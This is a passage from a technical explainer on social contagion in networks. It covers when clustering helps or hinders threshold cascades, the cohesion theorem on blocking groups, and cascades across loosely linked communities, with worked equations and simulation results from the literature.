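The last row of the table implies that the lattice gets more adopters in the first step whenever p2 > p1/(1 − p1). With p1 = 0.2, for example, p2 only has to exceed 0.25. If only the first step mattered, almost any reinforcement would make clustering worthwhile.

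Clustering becomes a disadvantage in the second step. Suppose everyone reached adopts. In the random network, each of the ten new adopters has five neighbours whom the behaviour has not yet reached, so the next step reaches 50 people and the one after that 250. On the ring, the new adopters are the three people on either side of the seeds, and the next step reaches the three people beyond them on each side. Each step therefore reaches six people until the two fronts meet.

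On the random network, almost no one hears from a second neighbour while the behaviour is still rare, so p2 has no effect on whether it takes off. Watts's condition therefore applies, with a neighbour's chance of adopting within T steps in place of F_1:

1 − (1 − p1)^T ≥ 1/(k − 1)

The smallest p1 that satisfies it is:

| Neighbours k | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.184 | 0.078 |
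| 6 | 0.200 | 0.106 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.057 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 0.053 | 0.027 | 0.011 |

For the lattice, Wan and colleagues ask when the seeds produce at least as many adopters as there are seeds. With k = 6, i = 2 and T = 1, this means 6·p1 + 4(1 − p1)·p2 ≥ 2, or

p2 ≥ (1 − 3·p1) / (2(1 − p1))

If no one adopts below the threshold (p1 = 0), p2 must be at least 0.5. The minimum falls to 0.39 at p1 = 0.1 and 0.25 at p1 = 0.2. (The general solution printed in the paper gives 1 − p2 where it should give p2.) In simulations the lattice needs higher values, because one successful step does not guarantee the next. A ring has only two directions in which the behaviour can spread, so a series of failures at the front can stop it.

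With p1 = 0.1 and p2 = 0.9, two seeds on the random network produce one adopter on average, and each later adopter produces 0.5, so the behaviour dies out. On the lattice, the same two seeds produce 3.8. With p1 = 0.25 and p2 = 0.3, two seeds initially produce 2.5 adopters on the random network and 2.4 on the lattice. But each later adopter on the random network produces 1.25 on average, while the number of people within reach on the lattice doesn't grow.

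### The share of cases in which clustering wins

Every pair of values with p1 ≤ p2 leads to one of four outcomes:

| Chance below the threshold, p1 | Chance above it, p2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The behaviour spreads further on the lattice |
| Just high enough for a random network | Little higher than p1 | It spreads further on the random network |
| High | High | It fills both networks, and the random one sooner |
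| Low | Low | It spreads little on either |

Wan and colleagues count one network as better than another if its average share of adopters is at least five percentage points higher. By this measure, clustered networks do better in 22% of the space of possible p1 and p2 values when k = 10, i = 2 and T = 1, and in less of it in every other setting they tried. Replacing the five-point margin with a statistical test of the difference enlarges the region where clustered networks do better, most clearly when people have few neighbours, but it still covers less than half of the space.

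The 22% is a share of an area on a graph, in which every combination of p1 and p2 counts equally. The share of real behaviours that would benefit from clustering could be different, because real behaviours may bunch together in one corner of the graph. Wan and colleagues address this by looking at the ratio of p2 to p1. The smallest ratio at which clustered networks reached the 5% margin was 1.90, with k = 20, i = 2 and T = 1. Wan and colleagues argue that studies of peer influence rarely find a ratio above two.

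That ratio applies to a fully clustered lattice, where every link is local. A network with separate triangles keeps most of its reach, and the F_2 criterion requires a ratio of only ((k − 1)/(k − 2))² at the critical point, which is 1.11 for k = 20. A little clustering can therefore help even when a lattice does not.

Three changes shrink the region in which clustering wins.

When T is longer, each adopter can try each neighbour several times, so behaviours can spread on random networks at a lower p1. Most behaviours then fill both networks, and they fill the random one faster. If adopters remain influential for the whole run, a behaviour spreads further on the lattice than on the random network only when p1 is almost zero. If p1 is exactly zero, it spreads further on the lattice for any p2 above zero.

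When the reinforcement threshold i is higher, people on the lattice must hear from more neighbours before p2 applies, so p2 has to be closer to 1 for the lattice to do better than the random network. The random network is unaffected, and it does better over a larger region of parameter values.

Giving each node more neighbours (a higher k) lowers the p1 that a random network needs. It also lowers the p2 that the lattice needs, but the net effect favours the random network. The exception is at degrees of 4 to 8, where the two networks differ less in how far a behaviour spreads and the five-point margin is harder to reach.

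Some modelling choices favour clustering. On a two-dimensional lattice, where each person's neighbours surround them on a grid, a behaviour can get around people who don't adopt, and it spreads at lower values of p1 and p2 than on a ring. Letting adoption chances vary randomly from one exposure to the next made little difference.

Partial rewiring doesn't always give a result between those of the lattice and the fully random network. In networks with k = 8, i = 2 and T = 1, a behaviour with p1 of 0.01 or less and p2 = 1 filled the lattice but failed once half the links were random. Near the boundaries between outcomes, as at p1 = 0.1 and p2 = 0.5, moderate rewiring spread the behaviour more widely than either extreme. When influence was permanent and p1 was 0.001, rewiring up to about 10% of the links sped up the spread, and further rewiring slowed it.

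Wan and colleagues also simulated Centola's experiment, using two-dimensional lattices of 128 and 144 people, one seed, i = 2 and T of 1 or 2. Depending on p1 and p2, the behaviour spread only on the clustered networks, only on the random ones, on both, or on neither. Going from six neighbours to eight, or from one time step to two, narrowed the range of p1 and p2 values at which clustering did better.

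His design favoured clustering in several ways. The lattices were two-dimensional, people had few neighbours, and one email per adopter can soon get lost in an inbox, which corresponds to a short T. In the simulations, the random network was always faster when the behaviour spread through the whole of both networks, so a fourfold advantage in speed for the clustered networks points to a low p1 and a high p2. The result could also be due to chance. At p1 = 0.2 and p2 between 0.4 and 0.8, single runs varied so much that one on a clustered network could beat one on a random network even when the random network did better on average.

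### When rare adoption is enough to favour long links

The case for clustering in social contagion goes back to work by Centola and Michael Macy in 2007. According to *Complex Contagions*, a summary on the website of Centola's research group, they found that long links can impede diffusion as thresholds rise, because diffusion depends on how many links join two parts of the network and not only on how far they reach. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, showed that a small amount of randomness in adoption can reverse this effect.

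The analysis starts with a ring lattice of degree four, in which a node activates for certain once two neighbours are active. From two adjacent seeds, activation spreads one position per step in each direction, so it covers n nodes in n/2 steps.

Now suppose they keep only each node's links to its immediate neighbours and replace the rest with random links, so that the average degree is still four. The node next to the active stretch usually has only one active neighbour, and a strict threshold of two would stop the cascade. Eckles and colleagues therefore let a node activate with a small probability q per step when one of its immediate neighbours on the ring is active. The cascade then proceeds in two stages:

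1. The active stretch grows slowly along the ring, waiting about 1/q steps for each new position at either end.
2. Once the stretch has about √n nodes, it has about 2√n random links to the rest of the network. With that many links landing at random among n nodes, a few nodes are likely to receive two of them. Those nodes activate with certainty, and new stretches start growing around them.

The second stage works like the birthday problem, in which a group far smaller than the number of days in the year is likely to include two people who share a birthday. The total time is of order √n/q, up to slowly growing factors, compared with n/2 on the original ring. In large networks, adoption therefore spreads faster after rewiring if q is much greater than 1/√n, which shrinks as the network grows. In simulations with 1,000 nodes, it spread faster when q exceeded 0.0074.

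The chance of 0.0074 applies at every step, so a node with one active neighbour would activate with a probability of about 98% over the 500 steps the original ring takes to fill at this size. The result depends on active nodes continuing to exert influence and inactive ones continuing to respond. In the random-threshold models discussed earlier, a node that doesn't respond to one active neighbour won't respond later unless another neighbour activates.

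Rewiring a few links can slow the spread. Each missing link leaves a gap where the front must wait for a chance adoption, and with far fewer than √n random links, two of them rarely lead to the same distant node. Eckles and colleagues show that in this range the spread takes longer than on the original ring. The slowdown occurs because their model lets a lone active neighbour trigger adoption only through a ring link, and it disappeared in simulations where any link could do so.

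Long links can speed up a cascade even with a strict threshold of two, as long as the original ring stays intact. If each node keeps its four local links and also gets a few random ones, the cascade takes time of order n^(2/3), up to slowly growing factors. If the same number of links are all local, it takes time proportional to n.

Eckles and colleagues then simulated cascades on real social networks, including those of 175 villages in China, 77 in India and 17 in Uganda, and Facebook friendships at 40 American colleges. A person with two active neighbours adopted for certain, and one with a single active neighbour adopted with probability 0.05 per step. Rewiring 10% of the links at random shortened the time to reach 90% of people in all five sets of networks. Adding 10% more links at random also sped up adoption more than adding the same number of links that closed triangles. In the Chinese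 villages, 10% more random links sped it up more than 25% more triangle-closing ones. The direction of the results stayed the same when they lowered the single-neighbour probability to 0.001, and when they required half of a person's neighbours to be active, as in a fractional threshold rule.

### Where the researchers disagree

Sassine and Rahmandad (2024), in *How Does Network Structure Impact Socially Reinforced Diffusion?*, agree that even a low chance of adopting after a single contact favours random networks, because it sets off exponential growth. They place more weight on how long people stay engaged. If adopters soon stop influencing others, or if people who have heard about the behaviour soon lose interest, there is little time for a second distant contact. In their account, clustering mainly helps when repetition matters and people who have heard about the behaviour lose interest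 quickly.

All three groups accept that clustering wins when a single contact never leads to adoption. They differ on how far that result extends.

Eckles and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants a behaviour to spread create long links. They measure the time until a cascade covers the network, which always happens eventually in their main model. Wan and colleagues let influence end, so that a cascade can die out, and find parameter values for which it survives only on the clustered network. In their model, long links are better in most cases but not all.

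According to Wan and colleagues, Sassine and Rahmandad found that short influence gives clustering an advantage because it stifles spread on random networks and leaves clustered ones unaffected. Wan and colleagues' own simulations show that it hinders both. They attribute the difference to the earlier study fixing p2 at 1. With k = 4 and p2 = 1, extending T from 1 to 5 did not change the spread on the lattice, but with p2 below 1 it had a large effect.

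Neither of the other two groups quite tests the claim about receivers. In the model of Wan and colleagues, adopters stop transmitting after T steps, but people who have not adopted remember every neighbour they have heard from and never lose interest. Eckles and colleagues tried a version in which adopters became inactive with probability 0.5 and still found that long links sped up the spread, but non-adopters stayed receptive there too. If receivers' attention runs out, as with posts in a crowded feed, both results may understate the value of clustering.

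The older evidence for clustering also covered a narrower range of cases than it seemed to. Centola and Macy had tested random adoption by giving a person with two active neighbours a 0.5 chance of adopting, while the chance with one or three depended on the steepness of a curve. Wan and colleagues repeated the test and found that adoption spread faster on clustered networks when the chance with one active neighbour was 0.018, but faster on random networks when it was 0.12.

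### When separate simple contagions look like reinforcement

These arguments all depend on how much a second neighbour adds, which researchers often estimate from observed adoption. They plot the share of people who adopt against the number of active neighbours. A curve that starts low and then rises steeply suggests reinforcement, and so that clustering would help. Two studies from 2026 show that such a curve can also arise without reinforcement.

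Suppose a behaviour spreads by simple contagion in two communities. Each active neighbour has a 1% chance of activating a person in the first community and a 4% chance in the second. A person with five active neighbours then activates with probability 4.9% in the first community and 18.5% in the second. Because the behaviour spreads more easily in the second community, people there more often have many active neighbours. If 90% of the people with one active neighbour belong to the first community and 90% of those with five belong to the second, the pooled activation rates are 1.3% for people with one active neighbour and 17.1% for people with five. Five neighbours appear 13 times as effective as one, although under simple contagion they can be at most five times as effective.

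Tang, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent contagion complexity*, found this effect in simulations with these two contact chances. They used a stochastic block model with 256 nodes, a mean degree of 18 and a mixing parameter of 0.05, and let active nodes recover. A single curve fitted to the whole population had the S-shape that researchers associate with complex contagion. The effect required that communities were well separated, that the contact chances differed enough, and that people's contact chances closely matched their communities. When they assigned the two chances regardless of community, the whole-population curve was close to that of a simple contagion.

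The effect can be strong enough to look like a threshold. Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues (2026) study many loosely connected groups in *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions*. (Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend in pooled data reverses or disappears once the data are split into groups.) Within each group, every active member adds the same amount λ to the rate at which others activate. The groups differ only in λ, which ranges from 0.01 to 10. Low values are far more common than high ones. Active members recover at a rate of 1.

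In one example the groups have 20 members, and the number of groups with a given λ falls as λ to the power −6.5. Their formula gives the average λ among groups with a given number of active members:

| Active members in the group | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average λ of such groups | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.32 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

An observer who pools all the groups sees almost no transmission with up to five active members and rapid transmission from seven. This looks like a threshold of about six, but no group has one. Groups with a low λ almost never reach seven active members, so nearly all the groups seen at that level are ones in which the behaviour spreads easily. The result holds for weakly connected groups near the critical point, and the example uses a wide, thousandfold range in λ. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues present it as an explanation for the many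 threshold-like curves in real data, but they have demonstrated it only mathematically.

A planner who mistook the pooled curve for evidence of reinforcement might add triangles to help a behaviour spread. But the contagion is simple within each community or group, so triangles would slow it down. The same mistake would inflate the ratio of p2 to p1 in observational studies, so real reinforcement may be even weaker than the estimates that Wan and colleagues already consider too low for clustering to give an advantage.

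Tang and colleagues propose a way to tell the two explanations apart. They fit the data with one shared adoption curve and then with two or more, and check which version best predicts nodes held out of the fit. In simulations, the test selected one curve when all nodes followed the same complex rule and two when the data came from two simple contagions. The test requires the full network and a record of who was active at each step, and no one has yet identified the effect in data on a real contagion. Centola's experiment avoids most of the problem. He placed people in the networks at random, so neighbours had no more in common than strangers, and he compared the spread on the two kinds of network directly instead of inferring it from a curve.

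## Why dense groups resist a cascade from outside

Triangles can help a cascade that has already reached them, but it may never enter a tightly linked group. In the eight-node network at θ = 0.4, a cascade seeded at B filled the first group and stopped at E. Morris (2000) proved the general result for infinite populations in *Contagion*. Easley and Kleinberg (2010) give a version for finite networks in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, showing that only dense groups can stop a threshold cascade.

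### The cohesion theorem

Suppose every node has the same threshold θ and activates when at least a share θ of its neighbours are active. A group of nodes is blocking if each member has more than a share 1 − θ of its neighbours inside the group. The theorem is that a set of seeds fails to activate the whole network exactly when the remaining nodes contain a blocking group.

The first half of the proof shows that a blocking group without seeds never activates. If any members did, one would have to be first, and at that moment all its active neighbours would be outside the group. But more than a fraction 1 − θ of its neighbours are inside, so less than a fraction θ are outside, which is too few to activate it. No member can therefore be the first to activate.

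The second half shows that every incomplete cascade leaves a blocking group behind. When the cascade stops, the share of each inactive node's neighbours that are active is below θ, or the node would have activated too. More than a share 1 − θ of its neighbours are therefore also inactive, so the inactive nodes together form a blocking group that contains no seeds.

In the eight-node network, E has two thirds of its neighbours among E, F, G and H, and the other three have all of theirs there. At θ = 0.4 a blocking group needs more than 0.6, so this one holds. At θ = 0.3 it needs more than 0.7, E falls short, and the cascade crosses. (If a tie doesn't activate a node, a share of exactly 1 − θ is enough to block.)

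The theorem also predicts where a cascade ends. The union of two blocking groups is also a blocking group, because adding nodes to a group can't lower any member's share of neighbours inside it. There is therefore a single largest blocking group that contains no seeds. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Yildiz (2011) show in *Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks* that the cascade activates every node outside this group. Their result allows each node its own threshold, so each member of a blocking group must have a share of its neighbours inside the group greater than one minus its own threshold. The proof is otherwise unchanged.

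### Adding links until the barrier gives way

Let A, B, C and D all be active at θ = 0.4, and add links between the two groups:

| Links between the groups | What happens | Active at the end |
|---|---|---|
| D–E | E has one active neighbour out of three | 4 |
| D–E, C–E | E has two out of four and activates; F and G then have one out of three | 5 |
| D–E, C–E, B–F | E activates, then F, G and H | 8 |
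| D–E, C–F, B–G, A–H | Every node in the second group has one active neighbour, out of three or four | 4 |

With two links, the cascade gets past E but is stopped by a smaller group, F, G and H, in which every member still has at least two thirds of its neighbours inside the group. Three links are enough when two of them lead to E and the third leads to F. Four links have no effect when each leads to a different node. Whether a cascade crosses from one group to another therefore depends on whether several links reach the same node, as well as on the number of links.

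A member with a low threshold can also let a cascade into the group if it is in the right place. With only the link D–E, lowering E's threshold to 0.3 activates E and no one else. If the link runs from D to F instead, and F has a threshold of 0.2, F activates because one of its four neighbours is active. E and H then activate because each has one active neighbour out of two, and G follows. Many outside links have the same effect as a low threshold. If F had three links to the first group, half its neighbours would be active, so it would activate even at a threshold of 0.4, and the others would follow.

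Easley and Kleinberg's larger example has 17 nodes and θ = 2/5. Seeds at nodes 7 and 8 activate nodes 4 to 10, but two blocking groups, nodes 1 to 3 and nodes 11 to 17, stay inactive. Persuading node 12 or node 13 activates the rest of the second group, while persuading node 11 or node 14 activates no other node. If the behaviour becomes slightly more attractive, so that θ drops to 1/3, the same two seeds activate the entire network.

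### Overlapping neighbourhoods are not the same as closed groups

Morris defines the contagion threshold as the highest threshold at which a behaviour can spread from some finite set of seeds to an infinite population. It never exceeds one half in any network. This follows from counting the links between active and inactive nodes. If thresholds are above one half, each node that activates already has more than half its neighbours active, so it removes more of these links than it adds, and the count falls by at least one. The count starts finite and can't go below zero, so the cascade must stop. By the same count, if all thresholds in a finite network are above one half, a seed with ten neighbours can never activate more than ten other nodes.

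Networks in which every node has ten neighbours can have a contagion threshold of one half or far less. In a line where everyone links to the five nearest people on each side, the next person along has five active neighbours out of ten, so the contagion threshold is 1/2. In Morris's regions example, each region is a clique of nine people, the regions stand in a line, and each person also links to one person in each neighbouring region. Someone next to an active region has one active neighbour out of ten, so the contagion threshold is 1/10.

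The line and the regions have almost the same clustering coefficient, 0.67 and 0.62 respectively. Neighbourhoods on the line overlap continuously, so the reinforcement moves along with the cascade, whereas in the regions it stays inside each clique. A cascade can therefore spread easily or not at all when the clustering coefficient is high, depending on whether the network divides into groups.

### What the theorem assumes

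The theorem requires fixed thresholds and nodes that act only on their neighbours' states. It doesn't depend on the order in which nodes update. Morris shows that random timing makes no difference, as long as nodes switch only when the rule requires it and always get another chance to update.

Scattered seeds can raise the contagion threshold a great deal, but not on every network. If a tiny random fraction of an infinite population starts active, some blocking groups of limited size will contain no seed and will stay inactive. In the regions example, two neighbouring regions form such a group, so the threshold stays at 1/10. On a square grid where everyone has four neighbours, the threshold is 1/4 for a finite set of seeds. But no finite group on the grid gives every member more than half its neighbours inside the group, and Morris reads a result of Lee and Valentinyi as suggesting that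 scattered seeds raise the threshold to 1/2.

Dense groups lose much of their protection if members can switch by chance, because the cascade no longer has to come in from outside. In the eight-node network at θ = 0.4, a chance switch by F or G alone activates that whole group. Morris describes a result of Young for models in which players occasionally act against the rule and can also switch back. In these models, a behaviour with a threshold below one half takes over very fast when everyone belongs to a small close-knit group, even where it could not pass from one group to the next. Small dense modules of banks or AI agents are therefore a weaker safeguard if their members can fail on their own.

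Acemoglu and colleagues consider another kind of randomness, in which reaching the threshold only makes a person consider the innovation. The person then adopts it with probability p or rejects it for good. Blocking groups still stop the cascade, since the change only makes nodes harder to activate, but a cascade may now be incomplete even without a blocking group. With p = 0.95 and five seeds in a network of 1,000 people, the number of final adopters still varied widely over 5,000 runs.

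The theorem also assumes that each node decides alone. In the game from which Easley and Kleinberg derive the threshold, people gain by matching their neighbours. If E, F, G and H switched together, none would want to switch back, because all their neighbours would be active. A group may therefore join a cascade together even if its members would not join one at a time. *The Architecture of Social Networks and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Reich, 2026) studies diffusion when some people, such as friends and families, can coordinate in this way.

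### Clustering when seeds land at random

Acemoglu and colleagues use blocking groups to challenge the view that clustering helps behaviours with high thresholds. If a network of N people divides completely into r blocking groups, k random seeds land in at most k of them, and the other groups stay inactive. The number of adopters can't exceed the combined size of the k largest groups, which is kN/r if all are the same size. Three seeds in a network of 1,000 people with 50 equal groups can produce at most 60 adopters.

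Two networks of nine people have the same number of links per person and a threshold of 0.5. The first has three distinct triangles and a clustering coefficient of 0.42, and the second has no triangles. With one seed, the best bound is three adopters in the first network and five in the second. With two seeds, the bounds are six and nine. Other things equal, more clustering around each person provably lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged.

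A lower ceiling on adoption doesn't imply fewer adopters, since a cascade may stop well short of it, so the simulations are stronger evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues generated 1,000 small-world networks of 1,000 people for each rewiring probability and gave people uniformly random thresholds. With one, three or five random seeds, the average number of adopters fell as clustering rose.

That choice of thresholds favours their conclusion. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and everyone has z neighbours, each further active neighbour adds 1/z to the chance of activating, which is less than the 1/(z − 2) needed for triangles to help. The simulations therefore show that clustering can hinder a threshold contagion, but not that it does so when reinforcement is strong. Centola's lattices also had no closed groups that could lack a seed. Acemoglu and colleagues' more general point is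 that a dense group reinforces adoption only if it contains an adopter, which is least likely when seeds are few and random.

### Two loosely linked communities

Real communities are rarely perfect blocking groups. In a random network, a few members will have several outside neighbours by chance, and a cascade can enter through them. In *Cascading Dynamics in Modular Networks*, Galstyan and Cohen (2007) calculated how much outside contact a cascade needs to enter a community and how long the community delays it.

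The network has a community *a* of 5,000 nodes and a community *b* of 15,000. Each node has on average 15 neighbours in its own community. A node in *a* also has on average four neighbours in *b*, and a node in *b* has 1.33 in *a*. A tenth of the nodes in *a* are seeds. Once H of a node's neighbours are active, it activates with probability 0.1 per step. H is a fixed number of neighbours, not a share of them.

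With H = 2, activation spread quickly through both communities. With H = 4, it seemed to level off and stop, then rose again until every node was active, so the activation rate had two separate peaks.

Their formulas explain the difference. Let λ be the average number of active neighbours that a node in *b* has in *a*. The active share of *b*, written ρ_b, settles where

ρ_b = P(at least H active neighbours),

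with the number of active neighbours following a Poisson distribution of mean λ + 15ρ_b. For small λ this equation has a solution close to zero, and the cascade stalls there. At a critical λ that solution disappears and *b* fills up. The critical value is 0.72 for H = 4 and only 0.035 for H = 2.

Since λ equals 1.33 times the active share of *a*, community *b* takes off at H = 4 once 54% of *a* is active. Community *a* grows fastest earlier, when 42% of it is active, so the two communities' growth peaks at different times. At H = 2 the required share is under 3%, and the seeds alone exceed it. At H = 4 the peaks separate only when there are between 0.72 and 1.69 outside neighbours per node in *b*. Near the lower end of this range, the delay between the peaks grows without limit.

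At the critical value for H = 4, the average node in *b* has far fewer than four outside neighbours, but about 0.6% of the nodes have four or more. With 15 internal links per node, these few are enough to start a cascade inside *b*. The table shows the same effect on a smaller scale in the eight-node network, but here several outside links reach the same node by chance.

Because a node needs a fixed number H of active neighbours, extra links inside *b* spread activation without raising the requirement, which makes *b* easier to enter. When the threshold is a share of a node's neighbours, every internal link also raises the number of active neighbours the node needs. Galstyan, Musoyan and Cohen (2009) later found in *Maximizing influence propagation in networks with community structure* that simple ways of choosing seeds that work well in uniform networks can do badly in networks with two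 such communities.

### When a cascade starts in one module and enters another

*Cascades on correlated and modular random networks* (Gleeson, 2008) gives a method for calculating the average size of a cascade in modular networks with share thresholds. The method works up the tree as before but follows a separate probability for each module. *Dynamics on Modular Networks with Heterogeneous Correlations* (Melnik, Porter, Gleeson and colleagues, 2012) extends it to networks whose modules differ in how well-connected and poorly connected nodes link to each other.

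Take two equal modules in which every node has z neighbours, a share μ of them in the other module. Let y_1 and y_2 be the probabilities that a node in each module is active, judged from the level below. A neighbour of a node in module 1 is then active with probability s_1 = (1 − μ)y_1 + μy_2, and at the next level up, for an inactive node in module 1,

y_1 = Σ_m C(z − 1, m) · s_1^m · (1 − s_1)^(z−1−m) · F_m

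where C(z − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the z − 1 neighbours below. The equation for module 2 has the same form.

When almost no nodes are active, only the term for m = 1 matters. Each module then has its own growth factor from Watts's condition, κ = (z − 1)F_1, and the equations become

y_1 → κ_1[(1 − μ)y_1 + μy_2]
y_2 → κ_2[μy_1 + (1 − μ)y_2]

A vanishing seed fraction can start a global cascade if the largest eigenvalue of this pair of equations exceeds one. *Message-Passing Methods for Complex Contagions* (2017) gives a similar condition for networks with degree correlations. The eigenvalue always lies between κ_1 and κ_2, by the argument that *Cascades on Networks with Functional Structure* (2025) uses for networks with several types of link. A cascade can therefore start at every μ if both factors are above one, and at no μ if both are below one. If the factors are equal,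 μ has no effect on whether a cascade can start.

When the factors differ, mixing can prevent a cascade from starting. If κ_1 = 1.5 and no node in module 2 responds to a single neighbour, the eigenvalue is 1.5(1 − μ), so a cascade can start only if fewer than a third of the links run between the modules. With more mixing, too many of module 1's links lead to nodes that don't respond.

This condition concerns whether a cascade starts. Whether a cascade that has filled module 1 then enters module 2 depends on the full equation with y_1 = 1. Suppose every node has ten neighbours and a threshold of 0.25, so that it needs three active neighbours to activate. No node responds to a single active neighbour, so both factors are zero and a vanishingly small seed fraction does not start a cascade. But if module 1 is already active, solving the equation for y_2 shows that module 2 stays almost entirely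 inactive while μ is below about 0.052 and fills up above it. At μ ≈ 0.052, a node has on average about 0.5 neighbours in the other module, and just over 1% of nodes have three or more.

Melnik and colleagues tested the method on two modules of 10,000 nodes, with one link in 600 running between them. All nodes in the first module have four neighbours; in the second, half have four and half have twelve. They seeded 0.1% of all nodes. At thresholds between 1/6 and 1/4, the cascade filled only the first module, because most links in the second lead to nodes with twelve neighbours, which need three active ones. At thresholds of 1/6 or below, two are enough, and both modules filled. A calculation that ignored the modules overestimated how many easily activated neighbours the twelve-neighbour nodes had, and wrongly predicted that both modules would fill at thresholds up to 1/4.

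They also used networks of 25,000 nodes with communities of 2,500 to 5,000, a threshold of 0.18 and seeds making up 5% of the largest community. When μ was small, the cascade could not leave that community. It spread to the others once enough links connected them. When μ was large, the cascade failed again, because the seeds' neighbours had too many inactive neighbours in other communities.

According to *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* (2020), the method requires that nodes never deactivate and that another active neighbour never lowers a node's chance of activating. The network must also be random apart from its modules and degrees. Real networks do not meet this last requirement. Melnik and colleagues compared their calculations with simulated cascades on the Facebook friendships of 62,770 people at two Michigan universities, with 11% of links running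 between the universities. None of the calculations fitted the simulations particularly well, and activation was faster than predicted.

### Why the same boundary is weak against simple contagion

A blocking group stops a threshold cascade because a single active neighbour has no effect on a node that remains below its threshold. Under simple contagion with contact probability p, by contrast, L links across the boundary transmit activation with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L. In the eight-node network with four links between the groups, each leading to a different node, the threshold cascade at θ = 0.4 never crosses, while a simple contagion with p = 0.2 crosses with probability 59%. With 50 links, the probability is 92% even at p = 0.05. Once one member is active, the contagion can spread further through the links within the group.

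Easley and Kleinberg connect this to the role of weak ties, the links to acquaintances that often join distant groups. These links spread news of a new behaviour well, since hearing of it once is enough, but they spread the behaviour itself poorly when people want to see several others adopt it first. In the 17-node example, node 2 and nodes 11 to 14 each have a neighbour who has adopted the behaviour, so they know about it but still don't adopt it.

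Melnik and colleagues found the same contrast in larger networks with communities. For simple contagion with a fifth of the links running between communities, a calculation that left out the communities still predicted the size of the outbreak accurately. For threshold cascades on the same kind of network, it predicted almost no spread beyond the seeds at any μ, so it failed to predict the cascades that occurred at intermediate values.

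Simple contagion doesn't spread beyond a boundary when the group on the other side can't sustain it. In the network where one link in 600 runs between the two modules, a contact probability just above 1/11 was enough for the contagion to spread through the module whose nodes have 12 neighbours. The other module, whose nodes have four neighbours, had no large outbreak until the probability reached 1/3, because at lower probabilities each activation that crossed over died out after a few steps.

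## The level of modularity that needs the fewest seeds

Removing links between two communities protects one of them from a threshold cascade that has filled the other. But if the total number of links stays the same, each link removed from between the communities is moved inside one of them, where it can help a cascade that is just starting. In 2014, Nematzadeh and colleagues worked out how these effects balance. They put all the seeds in one of two equal communities and found that a cascade could cover the whole network from the fewest seeds when about 22% of the links ran between the communities. With fewer links between them, the cascade stayed in the community where it began, while with more, it needed more seeds to fill even that community.

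### Two communities, with all the seeds in one

The main network has 131,056 nodes in two equal communities, A and B, and a fraction μ of the links run between them. Nodes have 20 neighbours on average, but the links are placed at random, so the number varies from node to node, with about 96% having between 12 and 29.

Every node has a threshold of 0.4. The seeds are a share ρ0 of the whole network, but all of them are in A, so a share 2ρ0 of A starts active and B starts with no active nodes. With ρ0 = 0.17, 34% of A's nodes are seeds. The mixing parameter then determines how many seeds a node with 20 neighbours has next to it on average:

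| μ | Seeds next to a node in A | Seeds next to a node in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Such a node needs eight active neighbours, more than any average in the table, so the first nodes to activate are those that happen to have more seeds around them than average. The cascade continues only if there are enough of these nodes.

### The equations for the two communities

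The mean-field calculation is simpler than the tree calculation. Let ρ_A and ρ_B be the shares of A and B that are active at the end, and p_k the share of nodes with k neighbours. For community A,

ρ_A = 2ρ0 + (1 − 2ρ0) Σ_k p_k Σ_m C(k, m) · q_A^m · (1 − q_A)^(k−m)

q_A = (1 − μ)ρ_A + μρ_B

where m runs from θk, rounded up, to k.

The second line gives the chance q_A that a random neighbour of a node in A is active. With probability 1 − μ the neighbour is also in A, where a share ρ_A is active, and with probability μ it is in B, where a share ρ_B is active. In the first line, the term C(k, m) · q_A^m · (1 − q_A)^(k−m) is the chance that exactly m of a node's k neighbours are active. The sum over m gives the chance that enough neighbours are active to activate the node, and the sum over k averages this over node degrees. The first 2ρ0 counts the seeds, which are active whatever their neighbours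 do, and the factor 1 − 2ρ0 is the share of A that are not seeds.

B has no seeds, so its equation is shorter:

ρ_B = Σ_k p_k Σ_m C(k, m) · q_B^m · (1 − q_B)^(k−m), with q_B = (1 − μ)ρ_B + μρ_A

The unknown shares appear on both sides of the equations, so the usual method is to start from the seeds alone and recompute the shares until they stop changing. This finds the smallest stable solution. The equations often have another solution in which nearly every node is active, but the cascade stops before reaching it, at the first state where no more nodes can activate.

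The mean-field calculation is too generous to the cascade. An inactive node has not helped to activate any of its neighbours, yet the average share ρ_A includes nodes that activated with the help of all their neighbours. The tree calculation removes this error. It uses the probability y_A that a node in A is active while the node above it in the tree is still inactive:

y_A = 2ρ0 + (1 − 2ρ0) Σ_k (k·p_k/z) Σ_m C(k−1, m) · ȳ_A^m · (1 − ȳ_A)^(k−1−m)

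ȳ_A = (1 − μ)y_A + μy_B

Only k − 1 neighbours can help activate a node, although the threshold still applies to all k. The weight k·p_k/z replaces p_k because a random link is more likely to lead to a well-connected node. Once y_A and y_B have converged, the mean-field formula with ȳ_A in place of q_A gives the final share of A, since the node at the top of the tree has all k neighbours below it. This is Gleeson's method for modular networks, including seeds and varying degrees.

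If a node activates when it exactly meets its threshold, a fully active A can activate B once μ reaches about 0.19 in the mean-field equations for this network, and about 0.21 in the tree equations.

The published formula for the final share contains y_A where it needs ȳ_A, so as printed it leaves out each node's neighbours in the other community. *Network Modularity Controls the Speed of Information Diffusion* (Peng, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2019) and *Core-periphery structure induces double phase transitions in information cascades* (Nie, Shu and colleagues, 2026) give the correct form. Nematzadeh, Ferrara and colleagues (2014) also published an erratum to their paper in December 2014.

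### The first rounds, worked by hand

The mean-field equations can be worked through by hand if every node has exactly 20 neighbours and activates when it just meets the threshold, which takes eight active neighbours. With ρ0 = 0.17 and μ = 0.1, the active share of an A node's neighbours starts at 0.9 × 34% = 30.6%, and the chance that at least eight of the 20 are active is 0.25. A quarter of the 66% of A's nodes that are not seeds therefore activate, which raises the active share of A to 50%. At μ = 0.5, only 17% of the node's neighbours are active at the start, and the chance is 0.013.

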